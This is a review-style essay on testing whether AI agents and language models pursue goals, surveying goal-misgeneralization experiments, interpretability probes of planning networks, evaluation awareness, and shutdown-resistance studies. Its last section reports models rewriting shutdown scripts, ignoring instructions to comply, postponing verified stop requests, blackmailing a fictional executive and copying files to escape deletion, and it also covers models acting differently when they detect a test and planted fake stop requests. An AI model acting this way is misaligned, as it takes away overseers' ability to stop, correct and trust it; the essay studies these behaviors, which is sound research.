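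Engineers who can't find a target to edit may have looked in the wrong place. Arghal and colleagues found that editing one layer of their language model did not change its moves, even at points where they could decode the goal's approximate location.

Russek and colleagues also simulated an algorithm that falls between the patchwork robot and the target robot. It stores how much time it expects to spend in each later location, and separately stores what each location is worth:

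$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s')\, w(s')$$

$M(s,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to location $s'$ starting from $s$, with later visits counting for less, and $w(s')$ is the worth of $s'$. Suppose that from a distant aisle, $M$ is 0.7 for the charger and the charger is worth 10, so the charger contributes 7 to the aisle's value. If the robot learns that the charger is worthless, this contribution drops to 0 at once. But if it learns, while standing next to the charger, that pallets block the way, the 0.7 stored for the distant aisle stays the same, and the robot drives toward the pallets. A robot like this would pass a devaluation test and fail a blocked-route test, so engineers need to run both.

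### How much does one passed test prove?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a system's behavior to estimate the probability that it is an "agent", which we describe by what it optimizes, rather than a "device", which maps inputs to outputs. They start with equal credence in each and update on the system's movements using Bayes' rule. In their experiments, a triangle moves through a grid containing four colored balloons. A device chooses its move based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it, while an agent usually takes a shortest path to one of the balloons.

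Their "agent" covers both the patchwork robot and the target robot because, like Dennett's intentional stance, the method asks only which description predicts the behavior better. To separate all three kinds we need three hypotheses, and Bayes' rule for them is:

$$P(K \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid K)\,P(K)}{\sum_{K'} P(\text{pass} \mid K')\,P(K')}$$

$K$ is one of the three kinds, and the sum runs over all of them. The chances of passing in the example below are all invented. The robot reaches its charger when pallets block the usual route, and later uses the kiosk at its first opportunity.

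| Kind | Credence at the start | Chance of passing the blocked-route test | Credence after passing it | Chance of passing the kiosk test | Credence after passing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 33% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Flexible pursuit | 33% | 80% | 46% | 10% | 11% |
| Represented goal | 33% | 90% | 51% | 70% | 89% |

After the blocked-route test we can nearly rule out a habit, but a represented goal and flexible pursuit remain almost equally likely. More blocked-route tests would help very little, because each pass multiplies the odds of a represented goal against flexible pursuit by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, while the kiosk test multiplies them by 7. It would take about 17 blocked-route tests to match one kiosk test even if the results were independent, and results from similar blocked aisles would not be.

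The conclusion also depends heavily on our beliefs about the robot's training. Suppose the robot had often used vending machines, so that a patchwork robot would have a 50% chance of using the kiosk. If the robot then passed both tests, the probability would be 39% for flexible pursuit and 61% for a represented goal. Under the original numbers, if the robot passed the blocked-route test but ignored the kiosk, there would still be a 26% chance that it has a represented goal, because a robot with such a goal may not understand what the kiosk does.

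### Can the robot do what the test requires?

A robot that ignores the kiosk might be unable to operate it. The engineers can check by ordering it to swap its battery there. If it succeeds in 19 out of 20 attempts when ordered to, but uses the kiosk only once in 20 times when its battery is low, inability doesn't explain its behavior. Everitt and colleagues include this control in their measure of goal-directedness. They also gave language models a task that depends more on persistence. A tower of blocks collapses once it reaches a preset height, and the model can either rebuild it or give up.

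The robot might also be acting sensibly on a mistaken map of the building. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by decoding a map of the grid from their model's activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so those moves are weak evidence against a goal. But the probe that decodes the map can misread the network, so this check is only as reliable as the decoded map.

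Changing the warehouse might also make the task harder, so the engineers can test the robot in a mirror image of the building, where every route is as long as before. If it does much worse there, it was probably relying on details of the original layout.

### Can it learn during the test?

A system can still learn after its training algorithm stops. A robot with a memory can record that the lit charger failed, and a language model can read about its earlier failures in the same conversation. To prevent this, engineers can withhold the outcome, as psychologists do with rats, and restore a saved copy of the system before each attempt.

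Learning can also happen between attempts. Russek and colleagues describe algorithms that update their stored values offline by replaying past experience. With enough replay, such an algorithm can behave as if it were planning when it makes its choice. Engineers should therefore turn off replay between the change and the test, or at least record how much took place.

A different problem arises when a system has trained for a long time on the test itself. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a task in which a subject chooses action A or B and then arrives at place *a* or *b*. A leads to *a* 80% of the time, and B leads to *b* 80% of the time. At any time, one place gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the two occasionally swap. If a subject chooses A, happens to arrive at *b* and gets a reward there, a planner will tend to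 choose B next time, whereas ordinary model-free learning would favor repeating A.

But a subject could behave like the planner by learning two fixed rules, such as "after a reward at *a*, choose A" and "after a reward at *b*, choose B". Akam and colleagues found that agents using such rules looked like planners in the standard analyses. Heavily trained animals have a reason to learn such rules, because the rules earn more rewards than ordinary model-free learning. In the simulations, ordinary model-free learning earned a reward on about 59% of trials and planning on about 65%.

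*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a control that occasionally reverses which action usually leads where. A fixed rule then stops working, while a planner can update its predictions. Between tests of the charging robot, engineers could change which aisles connect to which rooms, so that no single set of turns keeps working.

### When the behavior fits several goals

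Watching a system for longer will not always reveal what it is pursuing, because some goal will fit whatever it does, as with the bottle cap. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that much stays uncertain even if we assume the system is competent and rational.

They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the action with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that its predictions about the effects of each action match what happens in training. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients of five equally common, unobservable types. Without any other drug, two of the types have a certain blood pressure level. Treatment 0 works for 40% of all patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the AI prefers treatment 1.

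Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both reproduce every frequency in the training data. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. We can't tell from the training data which model the AI has, so we don't know which treatment it would choose.

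They prove exactly when we can rule out an action. If each outcome is a success or a failure and the system has no other information about the case, we can be sure that it won't choose action $d^*$ in a new condition $z$ only if some other action $d$ satisfies:

$$P_d(z, \text{success}) > P_{d^*}(z, \text{success}) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

$P_d(z, \text{success})$ is the share of training cases under action $d$ in which condition $z$ arose naturally and the action succeeded, and $P_{d^*}(z)$ is the share of cases under $d^*$ in which $z$ arose. The right-hand side counts every case without $z$ as a possible success for $d^*$. For the medical AI, comparing treatment 1 with treatment 0 gives 0.4 on the left and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 on the right, so we can't rule out treatment 0. Suppose instead that the blood pressure level had arisen in 90% of cases under each treatment, and that it had arisen and the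 treatment had succeeded in 80% of all cases under treatment 1 and 30% under treatment 0. The left side would then be 0.8 and the right side 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so we could rule out treatment 0.

So training records are most useful for predicting behavior in conditions that came up often in training. Bellot and colleagues prove that if we know only that some part of the environment will change, but not how, we can't rule out any action. The same is true if the system has learned to pursue something other than the score engineers recorded, and we know nothing about how the two are related. The warehouse engineers may be in this position, since they scored deliveries and a robot may have learned to pursue a full battery.

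Predictions become more precise with observations from several environments in which experimenters have deliberately set some of the conditions, so engineers should vary the warehouse themselves instead of collecting more ordinary logs. The theorems also don't rule out putting the robot in the new situation and seeing what it does, but some situations are too dangerous or too unusual to stage. The theorems assume that the system chooses by expected utility, so they don't describe the light robot, which keeps returning to a dead charger.

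### Systems that recognize a test

A system that can tell it is being tested may act differently than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is evaluating it, or behave badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. An agent might therefore hoard memory in real use but not in a test, or the reverse. This problem already affects safety evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

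One control is to make tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated use of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with traditional evaluations on three measures of how well or how often the model recognized a test. In simulated use, all three were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use, much closer than in traditional evaluations. However, a system that was unusually good at spotting small differences could still behave differently in simulated use than in real use.

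Researchers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized the test, but this misses models that recognize a test without mentioning it, the problem that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses. They can also edit the model's internal activity to make it behave as it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that such edits can reduce test-aware behavior, but warns that probes for test recognition may be detecting the prompt's format. The effects of these edits on safety-related behavior have also differed in size and direction between models, so we can't assume that a model that recognizes a test always behaves better in it.

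### Copying text about drives

Language models are trained on text that includes stories about robots that refuse to be switched off and essays arguing that AI will seek resources. A model that resists shutdown in a test could be pursuing something or continuing the kind of story that the test resembles. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that unclear concepts, fragile datasets and too few causal interventions have led researchers to read too much into behavior that looks like human misconduct.

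Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. In one, GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and as less anxious after a relaxation exercise. The model may have been in a state like anxiety, or it may have given the answers that published writing would lead us to expect from a frightened person. None of the studies of models trained on text ran a test that ruled out the second explanation. Two language models classified the studies and agreed on 41 of the 43, but no human coder has checked their work. Although the audit was not about drives, a test that describes a threat of shutdown and records the model's reply has the same weakness.

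Schulz and Scheuber propose a forecast as a control. Researchers show the test materials to at least two language models from other developers, outside the experiment, and ask them to predict the result both for a person who has read the materials and for a model that has, using several wordings. If the forecasts match the direction and size of the effect, the experiment can't distinguish a state in the tested model from a continuation of text. If they miss an effect that persists in repeated runs, researchers should investigate what inside the tested model produces it, but the miss alone doesn't establish a drive or any other state.

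When asked about the anxiety study, three forecasting models from other developers all predicted that GPT-4's anxiety scores would rise after the traumatic story and fall after the relaxation text. This does not show that GPT-4 lacked a state like anxiety, since a model with such a state would have given the same answers. Before a shutdown test, researchers could ask outside models to predict what the tested model will do, then concentrate on the behavior those models fail to predict.

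A forecast does not work for a tendency that training has put into the weights, because there is no short text to show the forecasting models. Schulz and Scheuber suggest using a "told copy" instead, which is the model from before the training with the training examples, or a description of them, in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, reading about the training was enough to produce the behavior. If it doesn't, training probably added something, provided the copy can use such a description on another task. Even then, rewards may have strengthened a character that the model learned from text, such as a rebellious robot, which needs a separate test.

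### Exact copies

Schulz and Scheuber also recommend comparing a trained system with an identical copy that lacks the history in question. Any reliable difference comes from that history. To find out which part of the history mattered, researchers need a more closely matched copy. For the charging robot, engineers could train two copies on the same deliveries but give one a battery that never runs out, so that trips to the charger never lead to more deliveries. If only the copy with the ordinary battery learns to charge, the link between charging and later reward probably produced the tendency.

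This comparison shows where a tendency came from but not which kind it is. Schulz and Scheuber therefore ask researchers to record whether the training changed an ability or a disposition, and whether the change survives in a new conversation. If a model gathers resources only while certain text is in its prompt, its weights haven't changed. A tendency that remains in a new conversation is in the weights, though it could still be a habit.

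### Weak goals or strong habits?

A system that keeps acting for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit, or only a poor record of which action leads to which outcome. Psychologists disagree about which of these explains compulsive behavior. In an experiment that Schulz and Scheuber describe, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely than healthy participants to keep responding for rewards they knew had become worthless, and they also knew less about which response earned which reward.

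Schulz and Scheuber propose a way to separate the two explanations in a machine. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and another for much longer, make the outcome worthless, and test both copies without feedback. If the cause is a deficit in goal-directed control, both copies should keep responding about equally, and both should do badly on a test of which response earns which outcome. If the cause is excess habit, only the heavily trained copy should keep responding, and it should still do well on that test.

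The third test is to silence the network's pathway from the cue to the response. A habit-bound agent should then regain its sensitivity to the outcome's value, while an agent with a poor record of outcomes should not. Schulz and Scheuber consider this the most informative test for a language model. A model might show behavior typical of a habit just because it has read about habits, but silencing a pathway leaves the input unchanged, so nothing new in the text could explain a change in behavior.

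Nobody has run this experiment. It would work on the light robot if engineers could find and switch off the connections that turn a view of the green light into movement. But in most current networks, the same units take part in many computations, so engineers may not be able to switch off a habit without damaging the planning they want to test.

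## What has been found inside trained agents?

Most of the evidence comes from small agents that play simple video games, because researchers can redesign a game and run the same agent through it thousands of times. In the earliest experiments, researchers changed the game and recorded what the agent did. In later ones, they also examined and edited the agent's network.

### Coins, corners and keys

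Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels of several games. In CoinRun, the agent runs past enemies and obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agent usually ignored it and ran on to the end, still dodging enemies. It had kept its skills but used them to reach a place that no longer earned points, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization.

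Going right and going for the coin had earned the same reward in training. When the coin was placed at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another team, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also ran nearly the same experiment that Hubinger and colleagues had imagined with red doors. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to pursue the color more than the shape.

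Their game of keys and chests is closest to the worry about AI systems that gather resources. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio. In the test levels, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

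*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt this game and explains why training allows such a tendency. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that valued keys for their own sake would collect them a little too early, but it would still open chests and score almost as well as an agent that valued only chests. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, it would make long detours for keys that open nothing.

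The key-gathering agent could find keys in mazes it had never seen, which the light robot could not have done. But an agent that wanted keys only to open chests would have had no reason to detour for surplus keys. So the tendency continued after it stopped being useful, much as the target robot keeps charging when the motors draw power from the floor. The experiment can't show whether the agent had a goal of owning keys or a large set of responses to seeing one. The test also differs from a contingency change, because the agent had no memory and so couldn't learn during it that extra keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues say they haven't shown that any of their agents optimizes an internal objective.

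CoinRun also showed how easily a goal could be misread from a network's internal values. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, which might suggest that the agent was trying to reach the wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. Treating the critic's values as the agent's goal would have led to the wrong prediction that it would stop at the wall.

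### Eleven channels that track cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these agents, a network with 3.5 million weights. It had learned to find cheese that was always somewhere in the top right corner of a maze. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between that corner and cheese placed elsewhere. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

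Three distances in the maze predicted the network's choice at the fork with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps in the route. If the network were planning a route to the cheese, its choice should depend on the steps. Instead, it seemed to be drawn to cheese that looked close on the screen, which is more like the light robot heading for its green light. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one is active.

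They then looked for the cheese goal in the network's activity. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of the channels, the high numbers were where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their contents with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the agent's choices mostly, though not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

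Changing a single number, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze. The researchers scored these edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to the new target. The score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits worked less well when the target was far from the agent's usual route to the corner.

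Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. But the edits may have changed only where the network located the cheese, just as a robot with an edited "charger here" signal might try to dock with the packing bench. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They measured how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese. Adding the difference did not make the agent seek cheese more. This makes sense if the difference represents the presence of cheese, which the network had already detected. If it represented how strongly the agent was attracted to cheese, we would expect adding it to have some effect.

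Another problem is that an edit can work without recreating the state a network normally uses. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied the common method of steering language models by adding a fixed pattern to their activity. In two models, the patterns that worked were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical natural change. Replacing the activity at a single layer with the activity that normally goes with the target answer had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at all the remaining layers. The swaps between mazes are therefore better evidence than the single edited number, since they used activity that the maze network had produced itself.

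### Sokoban agents that plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. They did not build in a planner or a model of the game, but the network solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

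Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network with 1.29 million weights and found that six idle steps at the start let it solve an extra 4.7% of levels. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walked in a circle, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long pause, the agent went on to make the same moves it had made after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of cases. It seems to have learned to walk in circles to gain time to compute.

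Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square, which way a box would later leave it. They then edited the network's activity until the probe indicated a different direction, and the agent pushed the box that way 43.7% of the time. It would not push a box against a wall where the box would get stuck. In 77.8% of cases, the edit worked for at least one of the three alternative directions. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually came up with a better plan than the one they had imposed. They concluded that the network has a plan and acts on it, but they found "very little evidence" with the probes that it searches among several plans for the best one.

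Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They also trained probes on the raw picture of the board, to check that the probes reading the network's activity weren't working out the plan themselves. The probes reading the network's activity did far better.

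They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network so that it would plan the long one. Editing the last of the network's three layers made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The plans got better when the network had more time, and they emerged in training at about the same point as the ability to benefit from extra time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker and came mainly from examples, such as one in which the network planned a short route that turned out to be blocked and then replaced it with a longer one.

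*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025), a follow-up, explains how such a replacement could happen. In the network studied, 59 of the 96 channels store planned moves. A high number at a square means a box there will move in that channel's direction. The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Where a path meets an obstacle, the numbers become negative. These negative values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace them. Wiping the memory of the 59 channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The researchers found the same kinds of channels in four other networks.

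This is good evidence that a network can learn to predict the results of its moves without anyone building in a planner. In this way the Sokoban networks resemble the target robot. But none of these experiments located a stored goal of having boxes on targets, as distinct from a plan for getting them there. The goal may be in the weights, since some of them start a path at every target square, much as the weight $w$ made another robot favor a full battery. The natural test would be to make the network push boxes to some other kind of square, but Sokoban is poorly suited to this. The networks were also planning to do what they had been rewarded for, so they show that training can produce planning, but not that it turns a tendency that merely helped earn reward into a goal.

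### Reflexes in Craftax

A similar investigation of a different game gave nearly the opposite result. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find and change the goals of an agent trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns reward for a series of achievements. It was a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 5 million weights, and was trained for a billion steps.

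Probes trained on the network's activations to read what the agent was currently pursuing were very accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation. What the agent could see and what it was carrying often made the best next step obvious, so a probe could guess the agent's aim without any information from the network. Editing the network along the directions the probes had found did not change what the agent pursued.

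Editing the weights worked much better. The author made a copy of the agent and trained it for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalizing large changes to its weights. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for it to match the retrained copy on the new task.

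The author calls what they found partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes". They think the transplanted weights probably strengthened immediate associations, such as approaching coal when it is nearby, and did not redirect any long-term planning. Different goals also seemed to have their own sets of weights. If the goals had shared a mechanism, engineers could have swapped one for another, as they could by changing the target robot's stored number. Instead, they could only strengthen particular pursuits the agent had learned in training. This agent resembles the patchwork robot, except that a small number of weights controlled each pursuit.

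The evidence for reflexes is weaker than the evidence for plans in Sokoban, and the author calls the results of the transplants inconclusive. If the observation alone is enough to predict what the agent will do next, a probe of the network can't improve the prediction much, even if the network stores a goal. The transplanted weights also came from a copy that had been trained on the new task for 50 million steps. The transplants show how little of a network must change to give it a new pursuit, but they don't show that the original agent already had that pursuit.

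It is not clear why one agent planned and the other apparently did not. The Sokoban networks repeat their computation several times before each move, which may make planning easier to learn. But Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more ordinary design, so the game probably matters too. A Sokoban player who doesn't look ahead gets stuck, while a Craftax player can earn a lot of reward by responding well to whatever is nearby. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

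### Foraging in unfamiliar territory

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied this question in ForageWorld, which they built from Craftax. The agent lives in a 96-by-96 grid but sees only a small area around itself. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and food patches run out and slowly refill. It scores highest while its health, food, drink and energy are all above half their maximum. The agent has a memory but no built-in planner or map. Each time it dies, it starts again in a new arena.

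The trained agents first explored in widening loops that returned to the starting point, then began to travel directly between patches of food they had already found. They preferred patches they had visited recently, where they had seen more prey, and where they had met fewer predators. They did this in new arenas with their weights frozen, so they weren't repeating learned routes. This is strong evidence of flexible pursuit, and it shows how much behavior a reward for staying well supplied can produce.

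The researchers also trained a decoder on the network's memory, and it could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance. They interpret this as a sign of planning, but they made no edits to test whether the agent used this information. The position of an agent with fixed habits would also be partly predictable.

The result also depended on training the network to report its position relative to its starting point, in addition to earning reward. Without this requirement, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. So in this game, reward alone was apparently not enough for the network to keep track of its position in a form the decoder could read.

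In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that it is very hard to tell from behavior alone whether an agent is planning. They suggest that planning may come in degrees, which would help explain why the evidence from Sokoban and Craftax is hard to sort into planning and non-planning.

### The key that opened nothing

Arghal and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with keys on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text picture of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 of 100 runs, and 75% of its unnecessary moves were toward the key.

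In another test, the grid had two equally short routes to the goal, and one of them passed through a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of them, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key. With about 100 runs of each kind, this four-point gap could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the key made the model less successful.

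This resembles the behavior of the agent that collected too many keys, but the cause may be different. Langosco's agent learned to collect keys in a game where doing so led to reward. Nobody rewarded the language model for picking up keys in these grids, and its instructions were to reach the goal square. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. If so, the pull toward the key need not be a reinforced habit. Researchers could check whether reward produces the same pull by comparing two matched copies of the model, only one of them trained on grids where keys open doors.

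A nonlinear probe of the model's internal activity identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. On grids where it reached 76%, a linear probe reached only 39%. The decoded map was imprecise about walls, and the map became harder to decode after the model had written out its reasoning. The next move became easier to decode, with a separate decoder predicting it correctly 42% of the time before the reasoning and 66% after. Longer plans were harder to recover. At best, the decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

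These plans are much weaker than the ones in Sokoban, and it is unclear whether the model uses them. Edits changed the model's moves only when the researchers applied them to every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Editing every layer where the model reads the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so that result provides little evidence about whether the model has a stored goal.

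Another way to separate a pull like this from pursuit of the stated goal is to keep the situation the same and change only the goal. *EVOKE* (2026) does this with agents in 134 games they had not seen in training. The researchers made 812 pairs of goals that shared the same situation, history and available actions, but no action made progress toward both goals in a pair. An agent passed only if it chose a helpful action for each goal. Random choice would pass 0.3% of the time, and the agent they started with passed 19.5%.

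In more than half of its errors, the agent chose an action that would have suited the other goal. It seems to have responded to the situation and paid too little attention to what it had been asked to do, as it would if it were acting from habit. These errors don't prove that it had habits, because an agent that misunderstood the goals could make them too. But it passed more than twice as often after the researchers trained it on examples with deliberately varied goals, which suggests that it could have learned the difference but its earlier training had given it little reason to.

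## Do language models that resist shutdown or chase reward show a drive?

The language model that collected a useless key in a grid did no harm, but others have disabled shutdown scripts, threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair, and copied other models' files to save them from deletion. A model might do these things without a survival instinct, because it is trying to finish its assigned task, because its instructions conflict, or because the situation resembles stories in its training text.

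### Shutdown during a math test

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, asked language models to solve a series of math problems on a computer. The models ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, a message warned them that the next time they ran the command, a script would shut them down. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that in the first trials OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and still did so in 7 of 100 runs with one.

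Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the results. With no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the user's message included an instruction to comply, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this left its task unfinished lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the message included a statement that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

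Nobody told these models to protect themselves, and disabling a script is not a step in solving a math problem. Disabling it therefore looks like a new kind of means, as when a robot asks a worker to unlock a door. However, the models had trained on a lot of programming, where editing a script that gets in the way is often right. Chin reports that Palisade suggested a similar cause. Reinforcement learning on math and coding tasks mainly rewards a correct final answer, so it may teach models to work around obstacles, even when that means ignoring an instruction. If so, the models have a reinforced tendency to finish tasks, and they avoid shutdown only when it would stop them from finishing.

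Rajamanoharan and Nanda responded to Palisade's test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. It had been told to solve the problems and also to allow shutdown, and it could not do both. When they told it that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

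Thorstad describes two other changes they made, each of which eliminated the resistance. In the first, they told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, which was to keep requesting problems. In the second, they explained that the models were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. The second result is the hardest to reconcile with a survival drive, because a model that valued its own existence would have had more reason to resist. But Chin reports that Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. The two teams used different instructions, so we can't tell from these results which finding is more general.

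Ambiguity in the instructions can't explain all of the resistance, either. An instruction to comply even if the task is unfinished is fairly clear, and Grok 4 ignored it in two runs out of three. Palisade also found that models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. If the resistance came only from ambiguity about which instruction ranked higher, we would expect the opposite, because developers generally intend the system prompt to rank higher.

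A clear instruction to put shutdown first may only have counteracted a tendency to resist it, which Omohundro's definition of a drive allows, so the instruction's effect doesn't show that the tendency was never there. The experiments also don't establish whether the models were protecting only their current task or whether training had also given them a general tendency to avoid shutdown. Both would produce resistance during a math test, but only the general tendency would produce it when there was no task left to protect.

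### Requests that the agent can check

Thorstad warns against inferring much from one task, especially since most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from one model. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a much wider range of tasks. They took recordings of AI agents doing programming and command-line work, cut each one at ten positions, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to respond as if it were the agent. With 150 recordings, six versions of the request and seven models, this made 63,000 tests.

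An agent has a good reason to doubt a message telling it to stop, because attackers can plant false instructions in files that agents read. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a tool that checked whether a request carried a trusted operator's signature. With this tool, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. They also ran some tests without the tool, and planted false shutdown requests in data that the agent was reading. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

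| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

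Without the check, Anthropic's Fable 5 looks like one of the more resistant models. With it, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request to stop on these tasks and only one fake request, so it was probably just being careful about whom it obeyed. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most genuine requests but also most of the fake ones. An observer who counted only refusals to stop could therefore mistake caution for a drive.

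Some models kept working after the tool confirmed that the request was genuine. This happened in fewer than 1 in 100 tests on the developers' sessions, but it made up 61% of the non-compliance there. In one case, Kimi K3 checked a request and then postponed the shutdown, saying its work was "complete and unsubmitted". Once, when told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi took this as a reason to hurry. These reasons fit a tendency to finish tasks, but Biyani and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasons do not establish its motivation.

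One version of the request comes close to outcome devaluation. It told the agent that the team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes, so finishing it had no value. Non-compliance was lowest with this version in all three sets of recordings. In the developers' sessions the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. We would expect this if the agents were continuing in order to finish the task, whereas an agent that wanted to keep running would have had the same reason to resist as before. But the evidence is modest, because the requests also differed in wording. In the same sessions, the rate was 0.4% for a request that mentioned a human overseer but did not make the task worthless.

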